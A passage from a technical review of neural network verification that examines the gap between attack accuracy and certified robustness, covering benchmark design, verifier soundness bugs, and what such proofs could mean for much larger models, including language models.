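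Such a filter can widen the gap even when the network and verifier stay the same. Suppose that of 1,000 test images, 500 are misclassified or broken by an attack, CROWN proves 400 robust, and the remaining 100 are hard. A better verifier also proves 70 of the hard images, so attack accuracy is 50%, certified accuracy is 47%, and the gap is 3 points. On a benchmark made from the 100 hard images and 20 of the broken ones, the same verifier proves 70 of 120 instances. The upper bound is 100 of 120, so the gap is 25 points. It grew because the filter removed 880 images that were already settled.

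The filter also indicates how these networks were trained. Ladner and colleagues mention that training used CROWN, so the networks come from certified training and should be far easier to verify than adversarially trained networks of the same size. The results therefore do not show that verifiers can handle ordinary networks with tens of millions of parameters.

The competition also selects which networks are tested. An earlier version of the CIFAR-100 benchmark had four models, and the current one keeps only two, both medium-sized. The limit of 100 seconds per instance also follows from the rules, which allow at most six hours for a whole benchmark. At that limit, 200 instances take up to 5.6 hours.

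Competition scores are even less suitable for tracking the gap. A proof and a counterexample earn ten points each, so a high score may come mostly from finding adversarial examples. The organisers then scale the scores on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A tool that solves 10% of a benchmark one year and 90% the next would score 100 both times if it was the best in each year.

### An upper bound that went up

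The competition set oval22 shows that the attack side of the gap can also change. The upper bound on how many of the set's 30 problems a verifier could prove was 27 in the 2024 BICCOS paper and 29 in the 2025 Clip-and-Verify paper. No reason for the change appears in the tables.

An upper bound of this kind should never rise, because a valid counterexample stays valid and a better attack can only find more. The later attack may have missed two counterexamples that an earlier one had found. In that case, 27 is still the right bound, and BICCOS with clipping, which proved 27 problems, has proved every problem that can be proved. Alternatively, two of the earlier counterexamples may not have been genuine. Ladner and colleagues explain that before 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, which can make a robust instance appear non-robust.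 Two problems would then still be open. The two papers may also have counted differently.

The effect on the gap is large for such a small set. BICCOS went from 26 proofs and one unresolved problem in the first paper to 25 proofs and four unresolved problems in the second. Only one of the three additional unresolved problems comes from the verifier, which proved one fewer. Anyone who has the two disputed counterexamples could settle the dispute by running the network on them.

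### Vision transformers

Every network so far in this section consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, but transformers also use attention. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and computes a query, a key and a value for each patch, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies the query of one patch by the keys of all patches to get scores, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

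Attention is harder to bound than a ReLU because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose x and y each lie between −1 and 1. The tightest convex relaxation of their product includes the inequalities

xy ≥ x + y − 1, xy ≥ −x − y − 1

along with two similar ones from above. At x = y = 0 the true product is 0, but the relaxation allows anything from −1 to 1. In general the largest error is a quarter of the width of x's range times the width of y's.

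Splitting helps less than it does for a ReLU, where one split removes the error completely. Splitting x at zero only reduces the largest error in each half from 1 to 0.5, and another such split reduces it to 0.25. The error never reaches zero, but a proof only needs it to be smaller than the margin.

Bounding the factors of a product separately also loses information. If x and y are the same number between −1 and 1, their product is never negative, but a verifier that bounds them separately must allow −1. Queries, keys and values are all computed from the same image, so the factors multiplied in attention are related too. The softmax has a similar problem. If two attention weights can each be between 0.3 and 0.7, separate bounds allow both to be 0.7, although they must sum to 1.

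The competition's transformers are small for this reason. The α,β-CROWN team reduced them to two or three layers, with three attention heads per layer. They also replaced layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear step after training. With patches of 16 by 16 or 8 by 8 pixels, a CIFAR-10 image has only 4 or 16 patches. The two networks classify about 60% of unchanged images correctly, and the test radius is 1/255, half the radius used for the small CIFAR-10 networks discussed earlier.

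On one of these transformers, with about 76,000 parameters, Zhou and colleagues raised the share of proved instances from 59% to 61% by adding clipping to β-CROWN. The benchmark has 100 instances per network. The upper bound is 100% because the team removed every image that PGD could break in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps. They also removed the images that a method like CROWN could easily prove. An unknown number of the 39 unproved instances may have adversarial examples that PGD missed.

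The search is slow. β-CROWN averaged about 150 cases and 22 seconds per proved instance, or 7 cases per second, compared with 1,760 per second on the convolutional network Base. The comparison is rough because the hardware differs and the 22 seconds include computing the first bounds. At 7 cases per second, the 100-second limit allows about nine rounds of splitting if each round doubles the number of cases. Clipping reduced the averages to 85 cases and 11 seconds.

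The transformer and CIFAR-100 results are comparable only if instances with known adversarial examples are left out. The best verifier then leaves 39% of instances unresolved on the transformer and 37 of 168, or 22%, on the CIFAR-100 networks, which are roughly 200 to 400 times its size. Attention probably explains part of the difference, though no experiment here changes only the architecture. Training probably explains part of it too, since the transformers had mainly adversarial training, with at most a very small weight on a certified loss.

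### Why results from different papers do not form a scaling curve

A plot of published gaps against network size would mix all of these effects with that of the radius. Results from GPUPoly, Müller and colleagues' verifier, are an example. GPUPoly computes the same relaxation as DeepPoly on graphics processors, skips ReLUs it has already found to be stable, and can handle networks with nearly a million units. The table shows some of its CIFAR-10 results, with accuracies in percent and the median time per image in the last column. Müller and colleagues ran no attack, so the gap is unknown, but it can't exceed ordinary accuracy minus certified accuracy.

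| Network | Units | Training | Radius | Ordinary | Certified | Largest possible gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 3,010 | ordinary | 1/500 | 56.1 | 45.2 | 10.9 | 8 ms |
| Convolutional | 230,000 | CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 70.8 | 55.9 | 14.9 | 12 ms |
| ResNetTiny | 311,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 76.8 | 65.1 | 11.7 | 12 s |
| ResNet18 | 558,000 | adversarial | 1/500 | 82.3 | 64.8 | 17.5 | 397 s |
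| ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 37.2 | 26.8 | 10.4 | 17 ms |
| ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 35.6 | 22.9 | 12.7 | 35 ms |

The adversarially trained ResNet18 has a gap of at most 17.5 points. On the much smaller CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, also adversarially trained, CROWN left a gap of 14.5 points. Comparing these gaps doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the radius was 2/255 for the small network and about a quarter of that, 1/500 (about 0.5/255), for the ResNet18.

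The radius in this table depends more on the training method than on network size, although authors often test larger networks at smaller radii. Müller and colleagues chose larger radii for networks from certified training because these networks are more robust. The smallest network in the table has the same radius as the adversarially trained ResNet18, and the largest network has a radius of 8/255.

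Training method also affects running time more than network size does. The two ResNet18 networks have the same number of units, but the adversarially trained one took over 20,000 times as long per image, even though it was tested at a smaller radius. Most units in the DiffAI-trained network are stable, so GPUPoly can stop early on nearly all of them. The ResNet34 is three times the size of the adversarially trained ResNetTiny but took about 1/340 of the time.

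Some of the largest reported network sizes depend on an even narrower kind of perturbation. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe is VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Its instances range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A proof for one pixel covers a tiny part of the box that a proof for all of them would have to cover, so "verified a network with 138 million parameters" can mean very different things depending on how many inputs may change.

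Two papers that use the same name for a network may not have tested the same network. Wang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both report on a CIFAR-10 network called ConvBig, but Wang and colleagues' version classifies 55.0% of the images correctly even under attack, while Müller and colleagues' version classifies only 46.0% correctly without an attack.

To measure the effect of size, researchers would have to train one architecture at several widths and depths, with the same data and method and several seeds for each, then run the same attack and verifier on all of the networks at the same radii. The four MNIST networks come closest to this, but the radius changes with the width.

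## Testing verifiers on instances whose answer is known

An unresolved image may be robust, or it may have an adversarial example that nobody has found. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues avoid this uncertainty by choosing the answer first and then building a network for which it is true. Their program, VeriStress-GT, generates provably robust instances. True robust accuracy on such a set is 100%, so any shortfall in certified accuracy is due to the verifier.

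Troxell and colleagues complain that ordinary benchmarks have no true labels. The annual competition counts an instance as robust when nobody finds a counterexample, and it has settled some disagreements between verifiers by majority vote. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how this went wrong in 2023, when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance in a set of vision transformers. No entrant could find a counterexample, so the gap appeared to be zero. Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how it used an external solver.

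### Two ways to build a robust instance

One construction uses pairs of ReLUs of which at least one is always on. Let x₀ be the unchanged input, w a list of weights and γ a small positive number, and write t for w·(x − x₀). Each pair consists of

a = max(γ + t, 0), b = max(γ − t, 0)

The inputs of the two units add up to 2γ, so for any t at least one of them is γ or more, and the larger of a and b is therefore at least γ. The network takes this larger value for every pair and uses the smallest of these values as the score of the correct class. All other scores are fixed at 0, so the margin is at least γ.

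The proof is two lines long, but a verifier can easily fail to find it. If γ is 0.1 and t ranges from −1 to 1 within the box, the input of each unit ranges from −0.9 to 1.1, and both units are unstable. A verifier that uses only these ranges cannot rule out that a and b are both 0, so it cannot prove a positive margin. To do so, it has to track how both units depend on t or split cases. The largest networks in the set have 128 pairs.

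The other construction starts from an existing network, here one with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 5 to 100 units. For each wrong class, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest radius at which that class ties with the correct one. The smallest of these radii, r*, is the exact distance at which the input stops being robust. VeriStress-GT sets the test radius to a fixed fraction of r*, from 0.5 to 0.9999. If r* is 0.1 and the fraction is 0.999, the test radius is 0.0999. The instance is robust, but a tie between two classes lies only 0.0001 outside the box, so a slightly loose bound is enough to make the proof fail.

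Some labels are more certain than others. The label for paired ReLUs follows from algebra, while the one for the exact radius also depends on the solver's numerical precision. A third set, with 22 of the 225 instances, uses networks whose margin is a polynomial. For these, the program searches the box for a point where the margin is zero, starting from 50 random points, and keeps the instance if it finds none. These labels therefore rest on a failed search for a counterexample, the kind of evidence Troxell and colleagues criticise in other benchmarks.

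### What five verifiers could prove

Troxell and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and nnenum on a server with 32 CPU cores, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. This hardware puts α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage because it was designed for GPUs. The table shows how many instances each verifier proved robust. A dash means that the verifier could not handle the networks.

| Set | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
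|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired ReLUs | 14 | 13 | 2 | 6 | 14 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 24 |
| Contractive convolutional | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Attention, two sets | 35 | 35 | – | 35 | 17 | – |
| Polynomial | 22 | 16 | – | 11 | 0 | – |
| Three other sets | 73 | 60 | 51 | 59 | 60 | 31 |
| All | 225 | 193 | 122 | 188 | 160 | 102 |

(The counts for nnenum add up to 105, three more than its published total.)

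α,β-CROWN left a gap of 14.2 percentage points, and apart from the doubt about the polynomial labels, all of it is the verifier's. No experiment on trained networks described so far could attribute a gap of that size so completely.

No verifier was best on every set. PyRAT proved all 14 paired-ReLU instances in an average of 21 seconds, while Marabou proved only two. PyRAT encloses the possible values of a layer in zonotopes, shapes that record which terms different units share. This may be why it did well on pairs that share the term t. NeuralSAT proved fewer than half of the paired-ReLU instances, but on the exact-radius set it proved 27 of 31, while PyRAT proved only 19.

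The totals partly depend on which kinds of network a verifier supports. α,β-CROWN proved 33 more instances than PyRAT overall, but PyRAT proved none in the polynomial set or in one of the attention sets. On the 185 instances outside those two sets, PyRAT proved 160 and α,β-CROWN proved 159.

### Five measures of difficulty

To find out why verifiers time out, Troxell and colleagues compute five quantities for each instance, all without running a complete verifier:

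- The smallest margin, M, among inputs sampled from the box. A small M suggests that the instance is close to having a counterexample.
- The relative looseness of interval bounds, (M − L)/|M|, where L is the lower bound on the margin from intervals. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
- The share of units that are unstable according to interval bounds.
- The variety of local slopes, which is the logarithm of the number of distinct gradients among the samples after rounding.
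- The effective dimension, (Σ|gᵢ|)²/Σgᵢ², averaged over the samples, where g is the gradient of the margin. It equals 1 if the margin depends on a single input value and 100 if it depends equally on 100 of them.

Interval looseness and effective dimension had the clearest links to timeouts. In a competition set of 90 problems on fully connected MNIST networks, the last 16 problems had a relative looseness of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues regard this as the main obstacle in that set. In oval21, a set of 30 problems on convolutional networks, at most two of the five verifiers could solve each of seven problems, all of which had an effective dimension above 1,000. The share of unstable units had little effect on the timeout rate when the effective dimension was small.

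One of the constructed sets separates looseness from the other causes. Its instances have almost no variety in their slopes and an effective dimension close to zero, yet verifiers slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds became looser. However, the looseness measure divides by the margin, so it rises when the margin is small as well as when the bound is loose. With an interval bound of −2, it is 3 for a margin of 1 and 201 for a margin of 0.01.

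Verification also gets harder as the smallest margin shrinks. In a separate test on polynomial networks, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance, α,β-CROWN proved all five instances when a known point on the decision boundary was 0.005 outside the box, but only one of five when the distance was 0.0001. Average times stayed between 7.9 and 9.1 seconds as the number of inputs rose from 50 to 300. Troxell and colleagues rejected the number of parameters as a measure of difficulty because it does not distinguish easy large networks from hard small ones.

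These links come from instances whose outcomes were already known. Nobody has yet used the five measures to predict timeouts on a new set of trained networks.

### False answers

Known labels also expose wrong answers. Of the 225 robust instances, Marabou declared five non-robust, NeuralSAT two and nnenum one. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerance, since verifiers accept a counterexample that violates a constraint by a tiny amount. At 0.999 times the exact radius, a verifier can therefore accept a point just outside the box as a counterexample.

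The competition changed its rules in 2026 for this reason. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample must now lie strictly within the allowed inputs. If it does, but the network's output misses the required violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the verifier that submitted it still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer refutes another verifier's proof.

The opposite error, declaring an instance robust when it has a counterexample, is more dangerous. Troxell and colleagues also generated instances with a radius slightly larger than r*, which are certain to have a counterexample, and one verifier, which they do not name, reported some of them as robust. One of its routines checked each incorrect class in turn but appeared to return only the result for the last one, when it should have required a proof against all of them. If the network could be made to predict class 2 but not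 the last class, the verifier would still report a proof. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

SoundnessBench mixes ordinary instances with ones that contain a known counterexample, which no verifier should prove. Zhou, Shen and colleagues trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points near the edge of the box while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, none of which had been found by AutoAttack or by PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported false proofs for instances with planted counterexamples on two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small patches by their averages. Both verifiers computed bounds with the same library, which wrongly treated neighbouring patches as never overlapping. Taking the majority answer among verifiers could have made this worse, because two of them shared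 the bug. The library's developers have fixed it.

A proof can also be correct for the mathematical network and wrong for the system that runs it. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, while subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. The order of operations can differ between machines, and so can the result. In 2025, researchers showed that someone could build a network that exploits such differences, behaving well as a full-precision model but switching its classes in a particular deployment. It would mislead every sound verifier they knew of. Because these networks are deliberately built to exploit rounding, they do not show how often ordinary rounding invalidates a proof.

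In the invented example from the beginning, 600 of 1,000 images survived the attack and the verifier proved 450 robust, a gap of 15 points. If a bug adds false proofs for 20 surviving images that have undiscovered adversarial examples, the gap shrinks to 13 points, which looks like progress. False counterexamples for 20 robust but unproved images also shrink it to 13 points if the paper lowers its upper bound accordingly. Running the network on the supposed counterexamples exposes the second error, but there is no similar check for a false proof. Ladner and colleagues list as a long-term goal requiring verifiers to supply proofs that another program can check. The problem with deployed arithmetic does not change the gap, but the running system may be less robust than its certified accuracy indicates.

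### Making a network harder without changing what it computes

Li and Nguyen, in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* (2025), start from existing problems instead of building new ones. Their tool, ReluSplitter, replaces a stable ReLU with a group of units that computes the same function but is harder to bound. In their example, x₁ lies between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, so the unit max(x₁ + x₂ + 1, 0) is always on. The tool replaces it with

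a = max(x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, 0), b = max(3.5 − x₁ − x₂, 0), output = max(a − b + 4.5, 0)

The difference a − b always equals x₁ + x₂ − 3.5, so the output is unchanged. But the input to a now ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the input to b from −2.5 to 1.5, which makes both units unstable.

Li and Nguyen applied ReluSplitter to 41 problems on fully connected MNIST networks that all four of their verifiers had solved within 120 seconds. Given three times as long on the rewritten versions, NeuralSAT still solved all 41, nnenum 40, α,β-CROWN 38 and Marabou 28. The larger number of units does not explain the slowdown, because α,β-CROWN took only 7% longer on average on a control version of the same size with no added unstable units, but over 12 times as long on the ReluSplitter version. A few problems dominate the 12-fold average, since the median increase was only 10%. On two sets of convolutional networks,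 α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT timed out on 55 rewritten problems, and only seven of these were solved when the limit was raised to 20 minutes.

In this experiment, the original and rewritten networks give the same output for every input, so they have the same true robust accuracy. Their gradients also agree almost everywhere, so PGD should do equally well on both. Yet the verifier resolves fewer problems on the rewritten network. The gap therefore depends on how a network is written as well as on the function it computes.

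ReluSplitter keeps the original problem's label, so it cannot label a problem whose answer is unknown. It can still reveal errors, because a verifier that gives opposite answers before and after the rewrite must be wrong in one of the two cases. Li and Nguyen found no such contradictions, though nnenum crashed on some of the rewritten problems. The competition has since adopted the method, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists it among the benchmarks.

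### Built instances and trained networks

Zhou, Shen and colleagues defend the use of small artificial networks by comparing it to fuzzing, in which programmers feed a program odd, specially made inputs to expose bugs. The comparison is convincing for soundness, because a single false proof shows that a verifier has a bug, however unnatural the network. More verifiers can also reach an answer on small networks.

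This defence is weaker when the aim is to measure how much verifiers can prove. A paired-ReLU network gives the correct class a positive score and every other class zero for every input, so unlike a trained classifier, it always predicts the same class. The exact-radius construction can use a more ordinary network, but only one that a mixed-integer solver can already handle, which rules out the large adversarially trained networks with the widest gaps.

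The score also depends on the mix of instances. All five verifiers proved the 50 contractive instances, in which each layer shrinks any change to its input. Without them, α,β-CROWN's gap would be 18.3 points instead of 14.2.

The same experiment gives some evidence that rankings on built instances do not carry over to other problems. Marabou solved 20 of the 30 oval21 problems, more than any other verifier, while α,β-CROWN solved 15. On the 168 built instances that Marabou supports, Marabou proved 122 and α,β-CROWN proved 142.

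## What the gap can say about verifying much larger models

Verifiers have closed most of the gap on several small networks. Whether similar progress is likely on much larger ones depends on what caused the earlier changes. The table lists the main experiments described so far, with what each held fixed and what it changed. For experiments marked with an asterisk, which did not measure the gap, the figures are percentages of problems left unsolved.

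| Case | Held fixed | Changed | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-10 network from certified training | Network, radius, verifier | Attack: standard PGD to long PGD runs with AutoAttack | 1.6 to 0 |
| Adversarially trained MNIST network, Salman and colleagues | Network, radius, attack | Verifier: greedy to best layer-wise relaxation | 55.5 to 45.7 |
| CIFAR CNN-B-Adv | Network, images, radius, attack | Verifier: CROWN to BICCOS; also hardware | 43.5 to 10.5 |
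| BaDNB on CIFAR-10 networks, König and colleagues | Networks, radius, verifier | Time limit: 77 seconds to 1 hour | 11.3 to 6.7* |
| 225 built instances, Troxell and colleagues | Instances, time limit | Verifier: PyRAT to α,β-CROWN | 28.9 to 14.2 |
| Rewritten MNIST networks, Li and Nguyen | Function computed, radius, verifier | How the network is written; time limit tripled | 0 to 7.3* |
| Small MNIST architecture, Xiao and colleagues | Architecture, radius, attack, verifier | Training; also a shorter time limit | 76.0 to 0.8 |
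| Large binarized network, Jia and Rinard | Architecture, test radius, attack, verifier | Training radius: 2/255 to 8/255 | 7.7 to 1.3 |
| Two-layer convolutional architecture, Li and colleagues | Architecture, attack, verifier | Training and test radius: 2/255 to 8/255 | 9 to 26 |
| Fully connected MNIST networks, Wang and colleagues | Width, radius, attack, verifier | Depth: five to eight layers | 14.3 to 20.0 |
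| CIFAR-100 residual networks and a CIFAR-10 transformer | Verification tool, time limit | Architecture, size, dataset, training, radius | 22 to 39* |

Training narrowed the gap more than any verifier did. It removed 75 points on the small MNIST architecture, while all the verifier improvements from CROWN to BICCOS removed 33 points on CNN-B-Adv. In a chart of published gaps by year that ignored which network each paper used, both reductions would appear to come from better verifiers.

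Only the fully connected MNIST networks differ in little besides size, and they range from 500 to 800 ReLUs. The largest networks on which Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS have 31.6 million parameters and were trained with certified training methods. A model with a trillion parameters would be about 30,000 times as large.

### Two projected dates for one network

CNN-B-Adv has the widest remaining gap of the seven benchmark networks, so it is the natural one to try a projection on. In the papers that introduced them, β-CROWN left a gap of 18.5 points in 2021 and BICCOS left 10.5 points in 2024. A straight line through these two figures falls by 2.7 points a year and reaches zero around 2028:

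2024 + 10.5 / [(18.5 − 10.5)/3] ≈ 2028

For the 2025 Clip-and-Verify paper, Zhou and colleagues reran the older methods on the same hardware as their own. The 2021 method left a gap of 18.0 points and the best 2025 method left 13.5. A line through these two gaps falls by only 1.1 points a year and reaches zero around 2037. The two projected dates are nine years apart, although the network, images and attack are the same.

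Other reasonable choices give other dates. Starting from SDP-FO's gap of 31.2 points in 2020 and ending with BICCOS's original result gives 2026. Keeping β-CROWN's original result but replacing the default configuration of BICCOS with its basic version gives 2031. If the gap instead shrinks by a constant percentage each year, it never reaches zero, but it would fall to half a point, or one image out of 200, around 2040 on the original figures and around 2071 on the reruns.

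These dates are not forecasts, because a line through two points always fits and nothing in the data favours a straight line over a curve that flattens. If PGD missed adversarial examples for five of the images, the gap can't fall below 2.5 points however good verifiers become. Closing the gap on this network would also be weak evidence about larger ones, since the basic version of BICCOS closed it on the small MNIST network in 2024 but left a gap of 13 points on CNN-B-Adv.

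### What a study of size would need

Researchers draw different conclusions about scale from similar evidence. Zhou and colleagues point to additional proofs on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet to show that BICCOS works on large networks. Gokavarapu and colleagues cite the competitions as a record of the boundary between soundness and scale, though only to motivate their theory. Neither paper uses the gap to predict how verifiers will perform on frontier models. The competition doesn't provide a series of increasingly large networks that could support such a prediction. The largest network that Ladner and colleagues describe in 2026 is in its VGG-16 benchmark, which dates from 2022.

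A study of how the gap changes with network size would have to train one architecture at several sizes, using the same recipe and several seeds for each, then test every network with the same attack, verifier and radius. It should cover at least five or six sizes and report the compute used to train, attack and verify each network.

Lee and Chandrakasan found that PGD tends to overestimate the robustness of wider networks, so the same attack may be weaker on larger networks. With a weak attack, the gap could widen with size even if the verifier proved the same share of the truly robust images on every network. The attack therefore has to be strong enough for the largest network in the series.

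The time limit could also affect the gap. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a 2024 paper on attacks against models of different sizes, warns that experiments with fixed compute on a few model sizes support only limited conclusions, and that more compute for the attacker or the defender could change the results drastically. In verification, a verifier finishes fewer cases within a 200-second limit on a larger network because each case takes longer to bound. The gap could grow for that reason alone, so a study of the gap should report it at several time limits.

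The training set may also have to grow. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their Lipschitz-bounded networks, ordinary accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to overfitting on a small dataset and added generated images to counter it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that adding data without enlarging such networks eventually brings diminishing gains.

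No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. One of the closest is *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023), which trained a standard seven-layer convolutional network at between half and 16 times its usual width. The number of weights between two widened layers grows with the square of the width, so this is roughly a thousandfold range in size. As width increased, certified accuracy kept rising, but by smaller amounts, and the interval bounds became looser. The experiment measured certified accuracy on the training images and did not track the gap.

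Even with attack accuracies added, these results would not carry over to adversarially trained networks, because IBP training keeps the gap close to zero. On networks so hard to verify that certified accuracy is zero, the gap equals attack accuracy and does not grow with further difficulty. The gap can therefore track the effect of size only where the verifier certifies some robust images and fails on others.

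*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a design that avoids this, although it measures resistance to attacks and does not certify robustness. It trained language models of several sizes on adversarial examples until attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time, without losing more than two points of accuracy. The compute required grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78. As a test, a fit to the smaller models was used to predict the compute for the largest one, and the observed values fell within the predicted range. A verification study could likewise fix the share of images on which robustness must be proved, measure the compute needed at each network size, and hold out the largest network to test the fit.

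The number of parameters may still be the wrong measure of size. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes a method that computes provable bounds on how much each input feature contributed to a prediction. On a small mushroom dataset, the method's running time grew only linearly with the number of parameters. The one large jump in running time came between networks with one and two neurons. The number of iterations also jumped there, which indicates a more complex decision boundary. The experiment used a single test input, but it suggests that size affects running time mainly by changing the boundary.

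### Memory and money

Whether a verifier can run at all may depend on how much memory it needs, which the gap doesn't measure. A verifier like CROWN keeps the weights in GPU memory, along with matrices of coefficients that link each bound to earlier layers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, measured memory use on a network with 4,096 input dimensions and one hidden layer of 262,144 units. The weights take up about 4 GB, but a CROWN pass over a batch of 2,048 inputs needed 26.8 GB, more than the 16 or 24 GB on the GPUs that Ladner and colleagues list for the 2026 competition.

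Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods that developers use to train large models on several GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, gives each GPU a part of the matrix multiplications. With two GPUs, peak memory fell to 13.5 GB on each. But in deeper networks, the GPUs would have to exchange data repeatedly to compute tight ranges for the hidden units, so the method uses interval bounds instead.

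Intervals ignore how units vary together, and the resulting errors build up over the layers. On two MNIST networks from the competition, the bounds moved by up to 6 on the four-layer network and by almost 800 on the six-layer one. Splitting the work this way can therefore leave an image unresolved even though a single GPU with enough memory would have proved it robust.

The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores a slice of every weight matrix on each GPU and assembles a whole matrix only while a layer needs it. Its bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one GPU. On wide fully connected networks, it cut peak memory by 34% to 39%.

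These savings disappear in branch and bound, where the weights take up little of the memory. The verifier must store separate α values for the units in every case it is working on. For an MNIST network with 1.5 MB of weights, Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured peak memory use of about 1.5 GB with 4,096 cases at once and 0.2 GB with 512. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 95 MB of weights but needed more than 4 GB for its α values, and splitting the weights between two GPUs saved no memory. A verifier can use less memory by bounding fewer cases at once, but it may then get through fewer cases before time runs out, so a shortage of memory can widen the gap by causing timeouts. Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose splitting the α values next, and have so far run tests on only two GPUs.

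The gap also doesn't measure how much a proof costs. Müller, Brix and colleagues (2022), in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, price most of the competition's machines at about three dollars an hour, so a 200-second attempt costs 17 cents. In the earlier example where ten doublings of the time limit closed a 10-point gap, the last images took 57 hours each, or about 170 dollars. The cost recurs because an image classifier needs a new proof for every new image. Competition scores no longer reflect speed. In 2022, the fastest tool on an instance earned two extra points and the runner-up one, while in 2026 every correct answer within the time limit earned the same.

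### What a proof about a language model would cover

A pixel radius makes sense for images because a slightly changed photograph still shows the same thing. Text has no obvious equivalent. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. A verifier could draw a box around those numbers, but almost all points in the box correspond to no token. The proof would cover inputs nobody can type and might not cover a simple rephrasing.

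Another option is to list the allowed substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, the sentence has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A proof for all of them has a clear meaning, but it doesn't cover any other wording. Someone worried about misuse would want a proof for every text that a user could add to a request. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible additions of 20 tokens.

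The output is also hard to specify. A classifier's answer depends on one margin, but a language model runs again for every token it writes, and each run takes the earlier tokens as input. A positive margin for the first token proves nothing about the rest of the answer. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express properties that involve several runs of the same network. Ladner and colleagues report that a new version addresses this. But no format can express a requirement such as "gives no dangerous advice" until someone defines it precisely enough to compute.

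A language model's resistance to attacks usually has no certified counterpart. Researchers can measure how often attacks fail, but without a property that a verifier could prove, they have no certified accuracy to subtract and can't calculate the gap.

### The worst case

Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin trace this result to the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, which showed how to turn 3-SAT problems into verification problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula made of three-part clauses. A complete verifier that always finishes in polynomial time exists only if P equals NP, which is an open question.

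Gokavarapu and colleagues make the stronger claim that, for some families of networks, every complete verifier needs time exponential in the number of ReLUs. They conclude that scalable verifiers must be incomplete. NP-completeness doesn't imply this exponential lower bound. Proving the bound would also prove that P differs from NP, which nobody has done. Even if P differs from NP, the best verifier's worst-case time might grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential.

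Researchers used to get exponential lower bounds by assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some constant c above zero. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026 with a proof checked in the language Lean. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time, apart from a polynomial factor, as

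2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

For every positive c, this is below 2^(cn) when n is large enough. Lower bounds that assume the hypothesis have lost their support, although Fortnow points out that they may still be true.

The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster. The algorithm solves 3-SAT and its variants with longer clauses, but it doesn't speed up every NP problem, because translating a problem into 3-SAT can add many variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

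Worst-case difficulty also depends on more than the number of units. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that verification takes only polynomial time when every layer has a single unit, regardless of the number of layers. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) studies small networks that run repeatedly on their own output. With a width of only four units, the difficulty of verification rises from NP to NEXP and then to RE as the limit on the number of runs is loosened. RE includes problems that no algorithm can solve in every case. Language models also run repeatedly when they write text, but these proofs use networks specially built to simulate a computer, so experiments are still needed to find out how hard trained networks are to verify.

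### The gap and other yardsticks

The gap is useful for such experiments because measuring it takes only one attack and one verification attempt per image. It is also the most that a better verifier could add to certified robustness. If the network and attack are fixed, any research group can use the gap to compare its verifier with earlier ones.

The comparison stops being useful once the gap is nearly closed. In the reruns by Zhou and colleagues, GCP-CROWN, BICCOS and BICCOS with clipping each proved 48.5% of the images for CIFAR CNN-A-Adv, so all three left a gap of 1.5 points. Their average times per proved image were 4.8, 3.9 and 3.1 seconds. The time needed to prove a fixed share of the images still distinguishes verifiers when their gaps are equal. This time is also a better measure for studying the effect of network size, because it can keep growing with the network, while the gap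 can't exceed attack accuracy. But the verifier must be able to prove the chosen share on every network.

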